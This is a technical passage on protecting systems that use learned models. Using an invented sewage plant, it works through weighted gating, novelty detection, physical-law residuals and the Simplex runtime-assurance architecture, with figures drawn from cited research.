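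### Weights that change with the input

A gate solves the problem in principle by using different weights for ordinary and novel inputs. The plant does not need to be sure whether an input is novel, only to estimate the probability q that it is, before looking at the two models' answers. The learned model then fails with probability 0.001(1 − q) + 0.5q, and the mass balance with probability 0.05(1 − q) + 0.1q. These are equal at q = 0.11, so if both models' errors are equally harmful, the plant should follow the mass balance whenever the chance that the input is novel exceeds 11%. Novel inputs are 1% of the total, so a warning signal justifies switching if it is a little over 12 times as common on novel inputs as on ordinary ones.

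If another network is trained to set the weights, and its training records contain only ordinary inputs, it will learn to follow the learned model, just as the fixed weights do. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, give another reason for caution about letting a network learn the whole combination.

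In Mobileye's mathematical example, three sensors make independent errors at a small rate ε, and the camera is much harder to learn from than the other two. Separately trained models combined by majority vote reach an error of order ε². A single network trained on all the sensors together stays at an error of ε for a time T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn from the camera alone. If ε is one in 1,000, that is 1,000 times as long. Mobileye sells systems with separate parts and built the example to favour them, but the example shows that a network may be slow to learn from an input that matters only in rare cases.

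Evidence theory can change the weights without a separate gate. Each member divides a total of 1 between the possible answers and "either", which expresses ignorance. At the plant, the distance-based method from the discussion of overconfidence gives the low stage 0.07 for the reading of 10 and leaves 0.93 for "either". Suppose the mass balance gives the high stage 0.95 and "either" 0.05. Dempster's rule multiplies these shares, discards the contradictory part (0.07 × 0.95) and scales the rest to total 1, which leaves the high stage with 0.95. The learned member hardly affects the result because it has no records near this reading.

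The result is very different if the learned member is as overconfident as the classifier and gives the low stage nearly 1. The contradictory part is then 0.95 of the total. Dempster's rule discards it and gives the low stage more than 99.99%. Yager's rule assigns it to "either", which leaves 0.05 for the low stage and 0.95 undecided. Yager's result describes the available evidence much better and could prompt a call to an operator.

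*Anomaly Detection using Ensemble Classification and Evidence Theory* (Arévalo, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) uses the uncertainty left after fusion to detect conditions missing from the training data, and tests the method on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, a standard model of a chemical plant. However, neither rule will detect a mistake that the members share. Dempster's rule even counts a copy of a model as new evidence. If a model gives the low stage 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for "either", combining it with an exact copy of itself raises the low stage to 0.96.

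*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also raises the question of whether agreement is a good guide to trust. It presents a design for automated vehicles in which several different AI models interpret the surroundings. A monitor looks for inconsistent outputs, and a voter excludes the models that deviate strongly from the others. Like the check on the A321, this could exclude the one model that is right. The design can also switch control to a simpler path without AI, which provides some protection if most of the AI models share an error.

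### Decisions without an exact majority

Three planned routes for a car will almost never be identical, so there is no majority to follow. Averaging them can be dangerous. If one route passes a parked lorry on the left and another on the right, their average may run into it. Setpoints such as air flow are easier to combine, because a value between two sensible settings is usually sensible too.

Mobileye proposes a scheme called primary–guardian–fallback for such cases. The primary system plans a route, and the guardian only checks whether that route is acceptable. If it is, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the route of a third system, the fallback. For a yes/no decision such as braking, this is the same as a majority vote among three sensors. If the camera and the radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which necessarily agrees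 with one of them.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz present a theorem that if each part fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the whole scheme fails with a probability of order ε². Suppose each part fails with probability exactly ε. The scheme fails if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, which has probability ε². It also fails if the guardian rejects the primary's route, whether rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong. The two cases, a wrong route rejected and a good route rejected, each have probability ε²(1 − ε). The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote. The scheme therefore has the same weakness, and with ε at 0.6 it fails with probability 0.648, more often than a single part.

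The BMW system uses a similar structure. Its main channel combines data from all the sensors to plan a comfortable drive, while three separate checks, one for each sensor, test whether the car is violating a safety constraint. If two or more checks find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback route. Voting cannot settle a choice between routes, so the designers have the checks vote on a yes/no question instead.

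At the plant, the learned model could be the primary and the mass balance the fallback. It would be a mistake for the guardian to accept the learned model's stage only when the mass balance selects the same one. The plant would then switch to the mass balance whenever the two disagreed, so it would always run the stage that the mass balance selects and be wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs instead of 0.1%.

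A guardian with wider limits avoids this. It could apply the physical limits from the hybrid designs, which assume that the bacteria burn between 30% and 70% of the organic matter. It would then accept the learned model's correct predictions on mornings with strong sewage but reject the model's prediction during the factory's discharge, and the mass balance would turn on the high stage.

The guardian and the fallback still use the same formula, so they are not independent. Both fail if a tanker empties ammonium directly into the tank on a normal night. The guardian's range stays at 42 to 74 kg an hour, so it accepts the learned model's output of 58, and the fallback would give the same figure.

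## Detecting that an input is new

At the invented plant, a gate should use the mass balance to choose the blower stage whenever the probability that an input is novel exceeds 11%. The gate therefore needs an estimate of that probability from the sensor readings. A novelty detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but causes more false alarms. Machine-learning researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection.

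### How good the detector has to be

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes a wrapper that withholds a classifier's output when it detects a likely error. This turns some errors into omissions, which the rest of the system can notice and handle, but the wrapper also withholds some correct outputs. At the plant, the gated system uses the mass balance to choose the stage whenever the detector raises an alarm, so it has two sources of failure.

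Suppose the detector catches 90% of novel inputs and raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary ones. The learned model keeps control of the other 98% of ordinary inputs and of the 10% of novel inputs that the detector misses. Its failures make up

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.00147

of all inputs. The mass balance handles the rest, and its failures make up

0.99 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.00189.

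The combined system fails on 0.34% of inputs, or 118 intervals a year, compared with 0.60%, or 210 intervals, for the learned model alone.

With 10% false alarms, the system fails on 0.72% of inputs, which is worse than having no gate. Write r for the share of novel inputs caught and a for the false-alarm rate. The failure rate is then

0.00599 − 0.0040 r + 0.0485 a.

The gate breaks even when r is a little over 12 times the false-alarm rate a, the same ratio that the 11% threshold requires. If r is 90%, for example, the gate breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 7.4%.

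This total gives an unnecessary high stage the same weight as a missed one. If misses matter far more, running the high stage whenever either model selects it may still be better. That rule misses 5% of the necessary high stages on novel inputs, while the gate misses 14%. However, the gate runs the high stage unnecessarily on only 0.2% of ordinary inputs, compared with 5.1% for the either-model rule.

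### Distance from the training data

The most direct score is the distance between an input and the training records. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the readings usually vary together. For two readings, let z₁ and z₂ be their differences from their averages, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The distance d is given by

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

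Suppose the plant's ammonium readings average 22 mg per litre with a standard deviation of 3, organic matter averages 440 with a standard deviation of 60, and the correlation between them is 0.95. On a strong morning, with readings of 26 and 520, both are 1.33 standard deviations above average and d is 1.4. A smaller factory discharge might raise organic matter to 520 and dilute ammonium to 18. Each reading is still 1.33 standard deviations from its average, but d is 8.4 because the two have moved in opposite directions. For the original discharge, with readings of 10 and 700, d is 26.

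Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, measure how densely the records fill each part of the input range. They imagine points spread evenly over the whole range and train a decision tree to separate these from the real records. The tree cuts the range into boxes, and a box with few records for its size gets a low score. Each box has limits that are easy to read, such as "ammonium below 15", so engineers can see where they need more data. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that steers a robot along a wall was right on almost 100% of its training samples but only 66% of the test samples. Many of the test samples lay outside the range of the training data, where the classifier remained highly confident.

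Distances between raw readings work well for three sensors but poorly for images, because two pictures of the same object can differ in nearly every pixel. Engineers therefore usually measure distance between a network's features, the internal values from which it calculates its output. The detector can then miss differences that those features don't capture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used the Mahalanobis distance between its features to detect pictures of dogs. The distance was greater for a dog than for a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. At the plant, a network that relies on ammonium may retain little information about organic matter,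 so the smaller discharge could look like an ordinary night with a reading of 18.

Irrelevant features also add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful features, detection scores for four image classifiers rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful features differed for each kind of novel image, so a builder who doesn't know which kind will appear can't choose them in advance.

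### Low confidence

Another common score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen answer. This measures uncertainty about which known answer is right, and the classifier can be less certain about an ordinary input than about a new one. At an ammonium reading of 25, the plant's classifier gives each stage a probability of one half, so the detector raises an alarm even though the plant has many such records. At the discharge's reading of 10, the classifier is almost certain, so the detector raises no alarm.

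Li and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in image classifiers. Photographs showing several objects got high uncertainty scores although they came from the same collection as the training images. In a test of 14 networks, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of novel images also passed on average. A plant detector with those rates would raise false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs and catch less than 40% of novel ones. The false-alarm rate would be more than an eighth of the detection rate, so the gate would do more harm than good.

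### Disagreement within an ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one network, each trained on all the records from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. To score their disagreement, let p be the probability of the high stage and define the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 when both stages are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The score is

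H(average of the members' p) − average of the members' H(p).

If two members give the high stage probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 1. Each member's own entropy is only 0.01, so the score is 0.99. If both members give the same probability, the score is 0, whether that probability is 0.001 or 0.5, where the outcome is uncertain. On the night of the discharge, two networks that rely on ammonium would both predict the low stage, so the detector would not react.

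Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), they tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks and found that five did significantly better than one, while more than ten added little. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty on data increasingly different from the training data, and ensembles did best on most measures. Deep ensembles were so well regarded that, according to *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, people at a 2019 workshop on Bayesian deep learning often asked why there wasn't a workshop about deep ensembles instead.

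In *Deep Ensembles Work, but Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) showed that a single larger network can match the improvements in accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness that an ensemble provides. They also found that an ensemble's diversity, however they measured it, did not meaningfully help it detect novel inputs. In a second paper, *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* (2022), they recommended building ensembles from more accurate but less diverse members.

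This advice makes sense for reducing average error, but it isn't a reason for the plant's builder to drop the mass balance. A deep ensemble varies only the starting weights and the order of the training data, the changes that made the least difference to the errors of image classifiers. Its members usually share whatever shortcut the records permit, while the mass balance doesn't rely on that shortcut.

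Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using ensembles to detect new inputs. Disagreement among the members reflects uncertainty about which model fits the records, and this uncertainty shrinks as the records grow. With unlimited records, the members would agree on every input, including novel ones. In an experiment with three classes of image, Li and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a distribution over the weights of a network's last layer. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single model.

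More records of the same kind don't always show which model is right, though the argument assumes they eventually will. If organic matter were always exactly 20 times ammonium, no number of records could determine which of the two a network should use. A sufficiently varied ensemble would contain some networks that use organic matter and others that use ammonium, and they would keep disagreeing about the factory's discharge. Training from random starting weights doesn't guarantee this variety, so a builder would have to create it on purpose, for instance by hiding the ammonium reading from some networks.

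### Departures from a physical law

A detector can also compare measurements from the plant with the values a physical law predicts. The difference is the residual. If the works installs an ammonium sensor in the tank, the ammonium balance can predict its reading, which should stay close to zero while the bacteria are healthy.

This reveals the solvent, which the other detectors miss because it leaves every incoming reading normal. If the tank holds 2,000 cubic metres, its ammonium concentration rises towards 12.5 mg per litre according to 12.5 × (1 − e^(−t/10)), where t is the time in hours since the solvent arrived. It passes 1 mg per litre after 50 minutes. An alarm at that level would warn the operators well before the concentration reached its maximum, though they also need enough time to act.

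The residual also has blind spots. If the plant gives the factory's sewage enough air, the bacteria treat it and there is no residual, however strange the sewage is. If the plant wrongly stays on the low stage, the bacteria stall and ammonium builds up, so the alarm comes only after the wrong decision has begun to do damage. A stuck flow meter may also produce no residual, because the balance predicts almost no ammonium at any ordinary flow when the bacteria are healthy.

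Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, tested a related method on an artificial pancreas. Their test case was an insulin cartridge fault in the Medtronic 670G that held back insulin without leaving a trace in the pump's logs. A patient who sees high glucose may take more insulin, sometimes by reporting a meal they haven't eaten. When the delayed insulin is released, the doses add up and glucose can fall dangerously low.

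Maity and colleagues describe the body with three equations, for insulin in the blood, insulin in the tissue and glucose. They built a neural network whose connections follow these equations. Training it on a record of doses, meals and glucose levels estimates the equations' seven coefficients. The detector repeats this estimate periodically. Its score is the largest relative change in any coefficient from its normal value, minus 0.01.

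The data came from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Maity and colleagues used six fault-free runs to learn the normal coefficients and six more to set a normal range for the score, from −0.0216 to 0.0376. They then simulated ten faulty runs, five of which included a falsely reported meal. The scores lay between 0.27 and 0.58, so the detector flagged all ten. Glucose stayed above the safety limit of 70 mg per decilitre in all ten runs, so a monitor that checked only for low glucose would have raised no alarm.

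The large gap between normal and faulty scores is encouraging, but the study provides little evidence about false alarms. Maity and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage and set the range by conformal inference, which turns past scores into limits with guaranteed coverage. With six runs, the standard form of the method can guarantee at most six sevenths, or 86%, and it needs 19 runs to reach 95%. All ten faulty runs used the same dose and meal, and the paper reports no fault-free run with that combination. The researchers already knew about the cartridge fault when they designed the test.

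### When the dynamics change but the data look normal

*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by two of the same researchers (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026), defines unknown unknowns more narrowly than usual, as changes in a system's dynamics that do not shift the distribution of its data. Most detectors for sensor data look for such a shift, so they are poorly suited to these changes. Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contain both.

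They also criticise how researchers have tested detectors. One common practice is point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. If an anomaly lasts 100 time steps and the detector reacts only at the last one, point adjustment raises the share of steps caught from 1% to 100%. Another is to set the alarm threshold using the test data and their labels, which nobody has in operation. When both practices were used, simple methods without training matched or beat the leading detectors. Without them, the existing detectors did much worse on the new benchmarks.

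Banerjee and Gupta's detector, SPIE-AD, repeatedly estimates the equations behind the sensor readings and raises an alarm when their coefficients leave the normal range. They report that it beat all the other methods on all eight benchmarks. Papernotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, an unofficial summary of the paper, gives F1 scores for six of the benchmarks. The F1 score combines the share of events caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

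| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck (simulated aircraft) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| UAVSimG (simulated drone) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| UAVEMA (simulated drone) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| AIDCartridge (simulated insulin pump) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Medtronic (real insulin pump) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy (real brain recordings) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The scores are much lower on real recordings than in simulation. According to Papernotes, the method also misses some genuine events, assumes that a few equation terms can describe the system, and needs separate tuning for each application. F1 scores also don't directly measure whether a gate would be worthwhile, because they depend on how common the events are. The plant's detector with a 90% catch rate and a 2% false alarm rate would have an F1 score of only 46, since about two thirds of its alarms would be false, but it would still cut failures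 by over 40%.

The statistical tests that found no shift in the data compared only how often different values occur, not how one reading depends on another or on its own past. SPIE-AD uses the same sensor readings as the other methods, so the change must leave some trace in them. The smaller factory discharge is similar, because each of its two readings is ordinary and only their combination is unusual. A purely statistical detector might also find such changes if it modelled these relationships well enough. Physical equations help because they specify in advance which relationships should hold.

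### Limits that better detectors cannot remove

Combining several scores seems sensible because each misses different inputs, but the reported results are mixed. Zoppi and colleagues built a wrapper that combines nine scores, including agreement with a second classifier and the error with which a network reconstructs its input. They report that it catches a large share of errors, and all of them in some cases. Li and colleagues tested novel images and found that adding a distance score to a confidence score helped some networks on one collection of images but had no clear advantage on two others.

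No combination helps if novel inputs look exactly like ordinary ones. On the night of the solvent, the readings are the same as on any normal night. A detector that uses only these readings must raise alarms equally often on both kinds of night, so the ratio of the share it catches to its false-alarm rate is 1, and the plant needs a ratio of 12. If the two kinds of input overlap only partly, the share caught can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

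Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a detector trained only on familiar inputs can, with enough records, approach the best possible performance whatever the novel inputs turn out to be. They proved that it generally can't if novel inputs may overlap with familiar ones. Even without overlap, learning can fail if the family of rules available to the detector is too limited. It can succeed if the number of possible inputs is finite, no input is both familiar and novel, and the family of rules is rich enough. Fang (2024) points out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

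The plant could meet the condition that the number of possible inputs is finite, because its sensors have limited precision. If each of the three sensors distinguishes 1,000 levels, there are a billion possible inputs, and recording each one once at 35,040 records a year would take about 28,500 years. A proof that detection is learnable with enough records therefore does not show that a real plant has enough of them.

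Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure whether an input comes from somewhere new. Distance scores measure whether the network's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known answer to give. To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and novel examples, although real detectors have no novel examples to train on. Even with features from the largest network they tested, the classifier's error was more than 5% on the harder images.

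Training with examples of novel inputs helps only if the novel inputs the system later meets resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Modelling the probability of familiar inputs directly is also unreliable. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel ones a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the familiar data gives −2.5 a lower probability than 2, so the detector rates −2.5 as more likely to be novel, although 2 is far more likely to be.

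Most of this evidence comes from networks that classify images or text. It is a good reason not to build the plant's detector from the learned model's features or confidence. It is weaker evidence against measuring distance between three raw sensor readings, because the builder knows what each reading means and the detector can use information that the learned model does not use.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

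The plant needs to know whether the learned model is about to choose the wrong stage, whether or not the sewage is new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge detectors by how well they catch the model's errors. A model can be right on a novel input and wrong on a familiar one. It is also often unclear what counts as novel. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs by increasing amounts, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the photographs became novel.

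Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which images came from outside the original test set. They tested it on 54 combinations of 27 novel image sets and two networks. Even when the novel images showed things that the network had no class for, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the novel images were distorted or deliberately altered versions of familiar ones.

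At the invented plant, a perfect novelty detector would reduce the failure rate to

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00199,

or 0.20%. About half of the remaining failures are the learned model's errors on ordinary inputs, and the other half are the mass balance's errors on novel ones. A perfect error detector would reduce the rate to 0.055%, the share of inputs on which both models fail. But a builder who wants to train or test such a detector needs examples of the learned model's errors, and for unknown unknowns there are none.

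Guérin and colleagues suggest the simple step of fitting the detector only to training examples that the model gets right. Engineers usually fit it to all the training data, including examples that the model gets wrong, which teaches the detector to accept inputs like them. When the researchers left those examples out, one type of detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about the same share of its alarms were correct.

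Another approach is to check whether the model is using appropriate evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its output normally relies. The check is designed for images that look valid and produce a confident but unsupported answer. It would not help with the plant's learned model, because that model normally relies on ammonium and still has an ammonium reading during the discharge.

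The gate calculation assumed that the detector's misses are unrelated to the learned model's errors, so the model is wrong on half of the novel inputs the detector misses. But a detector built on the model's own features or confidence may well miss the same inputs the model gets wrong. The table compares the two cases, with false alarms still at 2%.

| Novel inputs caught | System fails if misses are unrelated to the model's errors | System fails if every miss is one of its errors |
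|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.34% | 0.39% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.75% |

If the detector catches 90% of novel inputs, the coincidence does limited damage because few misses remain. If it catches only half, and the other half are exactly the inputs on which the learned model fails, the gate raises the overall failure rate from 0.60% to 0.75%. This is because the mass balance takes over on the novel inputs that the learned model would have got right, and gets a tenth of them wrong.

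False alarms can also fall on inputs that the mass balance gets wrong. A detector based on low confidence raises many of its false alarms when the ammonium reading is near 25. That range includes strong mornings, when the reading is 26 and the mass balance chooses the wrong stage. If all the false alarms fell on such inputs, a system whose detector catches 90% of novel inputs with 2% false alarms would fail on 2.2% of inputs, nearly four times as often as the learned model alone. The works can check for this overlap in its existing records before it connects the gate to the blowers, which it can't do for the share of novel inputs caught.

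## Handing control to a safe fallback in time

Engineers at the invented plant can monitor the tank for signs of danger and hand control to a fallback while it can still help. Unlike a novelty detector, which has to classify the incoming sewage as familiar or new before anything has gone wrong, this approach requires only a fallback the engineers can trust and a calculation of how long they can wait before switching.

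The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers now use "runtime assurance" for the wider family of designs that monitor a running system and override an untrusted part.

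### The recoverable set

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, and a trusted controller, which is simple enough to analyse. The designers define which states are safe, then calculate the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. This set is usually smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a car heading for a wall at 100 km an hour has not hit anything when it is ten metres away, but no controller can brake it in time.

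A monitor checks the system's state at regular intervals. The advanced controller remains active as long as the system cannot leave the recoverable set before the trusted controller takes effect. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the trusted controller.

The switch has to come early because sensing and acting take time. Let x̂ be the measured state and R the recoverable set. Let τ_s be the longest time between a change in the system and the monitor's response, and τ_a the time the trusted controller then needs to take effect. Reach(x̂, τ) is the set of all states the system could be in at any moment up to τ later, allowing for measurement error, any action by the advanced controller and every disturbance the designers consider possible. The advanced controller may stay in charge only while

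Reach(x̂, τ_s + τ_a) ⊆ R,

which means that all of those states lie in the recoverable set. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for not considering a real-time deadline for correcting the system's course.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers do not need to do the same job. The trusted one can be slow or wasteful, as long as it keeps the system safe.

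### A threshold for ammonium

At the invented plant, the trusted controller can run the high blower stage all the time. The permit allows 5 mg of ammonium nitrogen per litre in the water leaving the tank. The highest recorded load is 6 kg an hour, which healthy bacteria can only just convert if they have enough air. If they stopped converting altogether at that load, the concentration in the 2,000-cubic-metre tank would rise by 3 mg per litre every hour. The engineers take this as the fastest credible rise.

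The ammonium sensor in the tank reports every 15 minutes and may be wrong by 0.5 mg per litre. After the switch, the extra air needs 45 minutes to stop the rise. With L for the permit limit, e for the sensor error and r for the fastest rise, the highest reading at which the learned model may stay in charge is

L − e − r × (τ_s + τ_a) = 5 − 0.5 − 3 × (0.25 + 0.75) = 1.5 mg per litre.

On the night of the factory's discharge, the learned model selects the low stage. Suppose the bacteria then stop converting ammonium. The sewage still brings in 4 kg of ammonium an hour, but in twice the usual volume of water, so the concentration in the tank after t hours is 10 × (1 − e^(−t/5)) mg per litre. Without a fallback, the concentration would exceed the permit limit after about three and a half hours, shortly before the discharge ends. With the fallback, ammonium passes 1.5 mg per litre after 49 minutes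 and the extra air takes full effect at most an hour later. The concentration peaks at about 3.0 mg per litre, or 3.5 if the sensor reads 0.5 too low.

### Why the causes need no names

The monitor is effective that night even though nobody at the works has heard of the food factory. It would work equally well if the learned model had chosen the low stage because of a programming error or a corrupted file. All these causes raise the ammonium level, and the engineers can use the permit to specify the dangerous level without listing the causes. This is the main argument for Simplex under unknown unknowns.

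It also makes the design less dependent on diversity. Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, about Sha's paper of the same name, summarise Sha's view that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on a simple, reliable core that ensures the critical functions. The mass balance and the learned model may fail together on some kinds of sewage, but the ammonium monitor can still catch the result if its own assumptions hold.

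Those assumptions are about the plant, and an unknown unknown can violate them. If the tanker empties 10 kg of ammonium nitrogen an hour directly into the tank on a normal night, the tank receives 14 kg an hour including the sewage. If the bacteria have also stalled for lack of air, the concentration rises by about 7 mg per litre an hour instead of 3. It goes from 1.5 mg per litre to the permit limit of 5 in about half an hour, but the fallback may need an hour to take effect. With a rise of 7, the formula gives a threshold of −2.5, so no threshold is low enough with these delays. A faster sensor would not be enough either, because even healthy bacteria with plenty of air can convert only 6 of the 14 kg an hour.

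Ammonium rises more slowly when the solvent poisons the bacteria. It passes 1.5 mg per litre after 77 minutes and the plant switches to the high stage, but more air does not help, and the concentration reaches 5 mg per litre after about five hours. The engineers calculated the recoverable set for healthy bacteria, so it is wrong once the solvent has poisoned them. The operators still have nearly four hours between the switch and the breach, which may be enough to start holding the sewage back. It would therefore be sensible to have the monitor check again an hour after the switch and sound an alarm if ammonium is still rising.

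A sensor fault can make the monitor useless. If the ammonium sensor in the tank is stuck at 0.3 mg per litre, the plant never switches, whatever happens to the water. Crenshaw worked on a laboratory testbed where a camera located small cars, which sometimes collided because their position estimates were wrong. In her redesign, the vision system also reports a confidence level for each position, and a car stops if that level is too low. In trials, the system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. The redesign helps only with faults that lower the reported confidence, and a stuck sensor may not lower it because its readings look steady.

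According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller typically performs a simple halt or uses classical control methods. Halting is an option for a small car but not for an aircraft in flight, and a sewage treatment works cannot stop the inflow for long. Designers of such systems have to show that the fallback can keep operating safely, possibly for hours, in conditions they did not foresee, which is much harder than showing that a vehicle can brake.

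### Switching back, and switching too often

Returning control to the learned model too early can bring the danger back. At the high stage, the bacteria convert 6 kg of ammonium nitrogen an hour while 4 kg arrives, so the concentration falls from its peak of 3.0 to 1.5 mg per litre in a little over an hour. If the learned model regained control then, with the factory still discharging, it would switch back to the low stage and ammonium would climb as before. The reading is low because the fallback is working, so it isn't evidence that the learned model is fit to take over.

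Engineers usually set a lower threshold for switching back, a method called hysteresis. If the plant waits until the reading falls to 0.5 mg per litre, the learned model regains control about 17 minutes before the discharge ends, too late to do harm. But if the factory discharged for ten hours, the plant would still alternate between the two controllers. A better rule would also require the learned model's current choice to pass the physical limits described earlier. The low stage fails those limits throughout the discharge.

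Too much caution about the first switch can also cause needless fallbacks. If the engineers plan for a rise of 4 mg per litre an hour instead of 3, the threshold falls from 1.5 to 0.5 mg per litre. The sensor's error alone could then trigger the fallback on a normal night, when the tank contains almost no ammonium. If the blowers deliver 2 kg of oxygen per kilowatt-hour, a needless two-hour fallback every day would use about 58 megawatt-hours a year, a sixth of what the low stage uses running all year. A town might accept that, but a learned model would be of little use if the fallback ran most of the time.

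Giving the advanced controller information from the safe one can reduce needless fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, that does this in a limited way for low-level control, and proposes closer cooperation between the two sides in perception. This might save energy at a plant, but designers would have to check each added connection as a possible source of shared errors.

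### A test on a real robot

Simulations can make the switching condition look much safer than it is. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They calculated in advance the positions and headings from which two simple steering controllers, one slower and one faster, could bring the robot back without leaving that margin. They did this separately for different path curvatures so that the monitor could use a larger recoverable set on an easy stretch than on a sharp bend.

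The monitor predicts where the proposed action will take the robot and switches to the fallback if the predicted state is outside the recoverable set. In most of the experiments, Jäger and colleagues created a fault by reversing the steering commands of an otherwise normal controller. They first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to calculate the set. Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, and the largest deviation was 0.98 metres.

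They then used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot.

| Look-ahead (seconds) | Largest deviation in the realistic simulator (metres) | Largest deviation of the real robot (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The simulator figures come from a single gentle circle, while the robot also drove tighter ones, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but unmodelled dynamics clearly had an effect. To stay within one metre in every configuration, the robot needed a look-ahead 15 times as long as the idealised calculation required. Jäger and colleagues found that value by experiment, with a fault they had chosen, and a robot on ice might need a longer look-ahead.

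The longer look-ahead provides a safety margin but makes the system intervene earlier. Using two fallback controllers was supposed to reduce this drawback, since the slower one can recover from more states and the faster one can complete the recovery. In the idealised simulation, the pair let the main controller stray slightly further before the switch. On the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, however, each fallback alone kept within the margin, while the pair broke it three times, when the system switched directly to the faster controller. An extra fallback is therefore useful only if the designers also get the switch between fallbacks right.

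The test with a learned controller was much smaller. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a human driver and let it steer the robot around an urban track three times, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The largest deviation was 0.41 metres, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude the start and end of the track, where jumps in the planned path triggered the fallback. Three good runs show that the parts work together, but they are too few to estimate how often the protection would fail. The monitor itself took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available in each control step.

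### What the aircraft practice requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269-21, 2021) sets requirements for this approach. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft containing functions that have not gone through normal aviation assurance, including machine learning. An example in the standard's appendix puts a pilot in the untrusted role. A system used on F-16 fighters lets the pilot fly until a collision with the ground is imminent, has an autopilot perform a recovery manoeuvre, and then returns control to the pilot.

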